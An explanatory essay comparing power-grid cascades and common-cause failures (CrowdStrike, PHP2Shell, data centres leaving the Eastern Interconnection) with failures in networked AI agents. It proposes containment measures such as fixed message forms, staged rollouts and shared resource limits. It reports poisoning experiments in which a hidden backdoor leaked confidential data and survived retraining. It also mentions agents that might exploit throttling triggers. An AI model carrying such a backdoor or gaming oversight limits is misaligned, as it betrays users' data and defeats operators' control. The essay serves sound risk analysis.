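Engineers can list every line that joins one interconnection to the next. Networked AI has two limits on how far a failure can spread, and neither has been mapped. An error that passes between agents can reach any agent that reads what another has written, including through a shared tool or a public web page. A flaw in a model or other software can affect every system that runs it, even if the systems are not connected.

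Companies usually can't see which models their partners' agents run on. Agents also increasingly rely on tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Some of these failures may be limited to a small size, but nobody can check whether they are.

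Restarting networked AI is easy in some cases and impossible in others. Within one organisation, engineers can save the state of a long task and resume it later, which is simpler than a grid's black start. If an agent has sent a payment or private data to another company, the owner has to rely on cooperation, contracts or courts to recover it.

Some damage also survives a restart. Reid and colleagues describe experiments by Boisvert and colleagues in which a small amount of poisoned training data gave models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The backdoor survived further training and leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time. Restoring such a model from a backup made after the poisoning would restore the backdoor too.

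### Failing together without any spread

A common-cause failure can occur without a network. Suppose 1,000 offices each run a copy of a model that misreads 1% of invoices, and a supplier sends the same invoice to all of them. If the copies made mistakes independently, about ten offices would misread it. If the copies behave identically, all 1,000 offices misread 1% of such invoices and none misread the rest. The average is ten offices per invoice in both cases. No office passes anything to another, so λ is zero, and disconnecting the offices would not help.

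The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was of this kind. At 04:09 UTC the company, which sells security software, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world. The file made the software try to read a 21st input when there were only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. No machine had caused another to crash. The hardware was undamaged, as it is after most blackouts, but someone had to repair many of the machines by hand. CrowdStrike took about six days to get 97% of its Windows installations back online.

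The flaws in the programming language PHP had a very different outcome, although PHP runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which the security industry named PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and millions by the next day.

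Hardly any of the attacks seem to have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation as of 26 October. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. Three days later Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, described real break-ins. The security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six, and another firm, Dream, reported a campaign against one brand of firewall:

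| Stage of the campaign | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found on the internet | about 19,000 |
| Left after a first selection | about 5,000 |
| Chosen as targets | 240 |
| Broken into | 24 |

The attacker had written a version of the attack for that particular firewall, and many experts expected most attacks to need such tailoring. CrowdStrike's update system had delivered the same file to every machine, but PHP attackers had to deal with differences between servers. Those differences kept the number of compromised servers far below the possible maximum, at least for the first week.

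It is hard to say how much the differences contributed, because many owners were also installing the fixes or taking their sites offline. The protection may not last. SC Media UK reports that the security company Trail of Bits had an unreleased attack that its chief executive said worked on standard server setups.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying AI models from several companies protects against common-cause failure only if the models fail on different things. In a test of more than 350 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues quote this figure, which appears to come from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others,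 so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than that.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

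A high correlation is partly built into this measure, however. Suppose every event is a fair coin toss, and two unconnected models each forecast 30% or 70% at random. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each model's forecasts have a variance of 0.04. Both errors contain the same outcome, so their correlation is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

This is higher than any of the measured values, although the two models share nothing. Real models forecast better than that, so neither 0.86 nor zero is the right baseline for them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes.

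When models check each other's work, even a modest overlap in what they miss can let many more mistakes through. Suppose three models review a piece of work and each misses 10% of the mistakes. If they miss them independently, one mistake in 1,000 gets past all three. If a fifth of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 2% of the mistakes get through, roughly 20 times as many.

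Companies may accept this because each chooses what looks best for itself. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker, yet leave them all worse off when they all use it than a mixture of less accurate, independent judgements would. The paper also notes that for many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about individual cases, so using a mixture may reduce accuracy only slightly.

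### When data centres leave the grid together

Northern Virginia has so many data centres that their protective equipment can disturb the Eastern Interconnection. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kV line there on 10 July 2024. Automatic switches tried to put the line back into service three times from each end, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays correctly cleared each one in less than a tenth of a second, but each caused a brief, deep dip in voltage.

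Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips, and normally they return to grid power almost at once. Many also had a control that switched the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute, and someone then had to switch it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and the grid lost about 1,260 MW of demand at that point. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 separate points of supply at 25 to 30 substations.

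The grid coped with the loss of demand, as frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it. The loss was almost entirely a common-cause failure, because the sites had similar rules for counting voltage dips and were exposed to the same ones. The line's automatic switching and the data centres' controls were each reasonable on their own, but together they cut off more demand than a large power station supplies.

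A larger disconnection on 22 July 2026 did include a cascade. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that a 230-kV line failed at 7:56 in the morning and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which made another 1,099 MW disconnect. The cascade in Spain had also spread through rising voltage. Measured in megawatts, the first wave had a λ of about 0.37, and PJM describes no third wave. Total demand fell by roughly 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two preliminary figures.

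PJM's operators corrected the imbalance in nine minutes. But similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 each involved about 1,500 MW, and the 2026 event was two and a half times as large. For scale, it was not far below 4,500 MW, the largest sudden loss of generation that operators of the Eastern Interconnection plan for. That figure isn't a limit here, because a loss of demand raises frequency instead of lowering it.

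### New rules for computing loads

When these events happened, American reliability standards did not cover data centres. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC recommended that grid companies study how much demand might disconnect at once and agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. NERC did not settle whether those customers should have to register with it. NERC (2026) later issued an alert listing "essential actions" for grid companies that had such customers or might get them within two years.

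On 16 July, six days before the largest disconnection, the federal regulator FERC issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). The order required NERC to submit the first compulsory standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. NERC (2026) published drafts covering how computing loads connect, what data they share with grid operators, and how they coordinate their protective equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposals passed their final ballot in October. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

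These first standards don't address the main cause. PJM doesn't expect rules on which dips and surges a data centre must stay connected through until 2027. The standards would also apply only to loads of 50 MW or more, and the 60 points in the 2024 event lost an average of about 25 MW each. That average doesn't show that most data centres would be exempt, because one data centre may have several points. But many small sites with the same settings can do as much harm as one large site.

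In 2006, Europe had trouble with small wind turbines that disconnected too easily. PJM points out that it had to deal with the same problem in wind and solar plants before the problem arose with data centres.

### Who draws the comparison, and who objects

Some reliability engineers apply grid research directly to AI. *Looking Forward* (2025) cites studies of cascades on power grids, divides an AI system into eleven layers from hardware up to agents, and calls for redundancy within and between them to isolate faults. Redundancy works well when a single part breaks, but it helps much less when failures have a common cause, because a spare copy of a model has the same flaws as the original.

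*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents run parts of a power grid. Each does its local job well, but nobody coordinates them, and their combined actions cause a blackout. The Virginia data centres support part of this scenario, because controls that suited each site disconnected thousands of megawatts at once. But those controls followed simple rules, and the grid stayed up.

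*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relies less on the grid comparison but reaches a similar conclusion. It cites research arguing that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and states that no single party can prevent compounding failures. The 2003 blackout is a fair parallel because most of the relays that spread it operated as their owners had set them.

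Most of the objections are to parts of this reasoning. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* questions how anyone can tell that models agree too much. Reid and colleagues recommend using a variety of models but concede that variety did not protect the AI Village. Grid researchers have also shown that a network's shape is a poor guide to where failures will spread, so people should be cautious about using a diagram of which AI systems communicate to predict their failures.

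The PHP scare raises a different doubt, because wide exposure was a bad predictor of how much damage followed, at least in the first week. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted.

### What would count as a boundary or as load shedding

For agents, the closest equivalent of a direct-current link is a fixed form, which lets an order through but leaves little room for hidden instructions. Reid and colleagues also suggest restricting agents to monitored channels and having an agent that cannot act rewrite any outside text before the others read it. If every piece of data is labeled with its source, engineers can trace bad data later.

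None of this would have stopped the CrowdStrike failure, because the file came through a channel that every machine was supposed to trust. To contain a failure with a common cause, a boundary has to separate systems that share a component. Software companies can do this by releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike has since promised to do. If only 1% of the machines had received the faulty file before the company withdrew it, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The same method could work for a new version of an AI model, although a subtle flaw in a model, unlike a crashed computer, might go unnoticed for weeks.

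Load shedding for AI would mean refusing some work to keep the rest going. Amazon's engineers did this when they slowed incoming requests. Reid and colleagues propose automatic limits on resources that many agents share, which would tighten in steps from slower service to a complete pause. They would keep the trigger points secret so that agents can't exploit them, whereas grid operators publish theirs because the relays in different areas have to work together.

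The blackouts suggest two cautions about using emergency cuts on networked AI. In Spain, the problem was voltage, but load shedding corrects a shortage of power. Similarly, cutting the number of requests relieves an overload but doesn't remove a false claim from shared files. In Texas, some of the ordered power cuts shut off the gas supply to power stations. Pausing all AI agents could also stop the ones that engineers need for the repair, so operators would have to decide beforehand which to keep running.

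Early cuts are also hard to defend afterwards. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline during the PHP scare, and nobody can say how many break-ins that prevented. If FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 MW of demand in Ohio in 2003, the blackout would not have happened, and its customers would have complained that the cut was unnecessary.

Someone also has to be able to order the cut. Within one company, the operator can stop every agent. Where several companies share a platform, their agreement can give the platform's operator that power. On the open internet, Reid and colleagues find no authority that can shut down agents across different owners, and the existing rules bind only those who choose to join.
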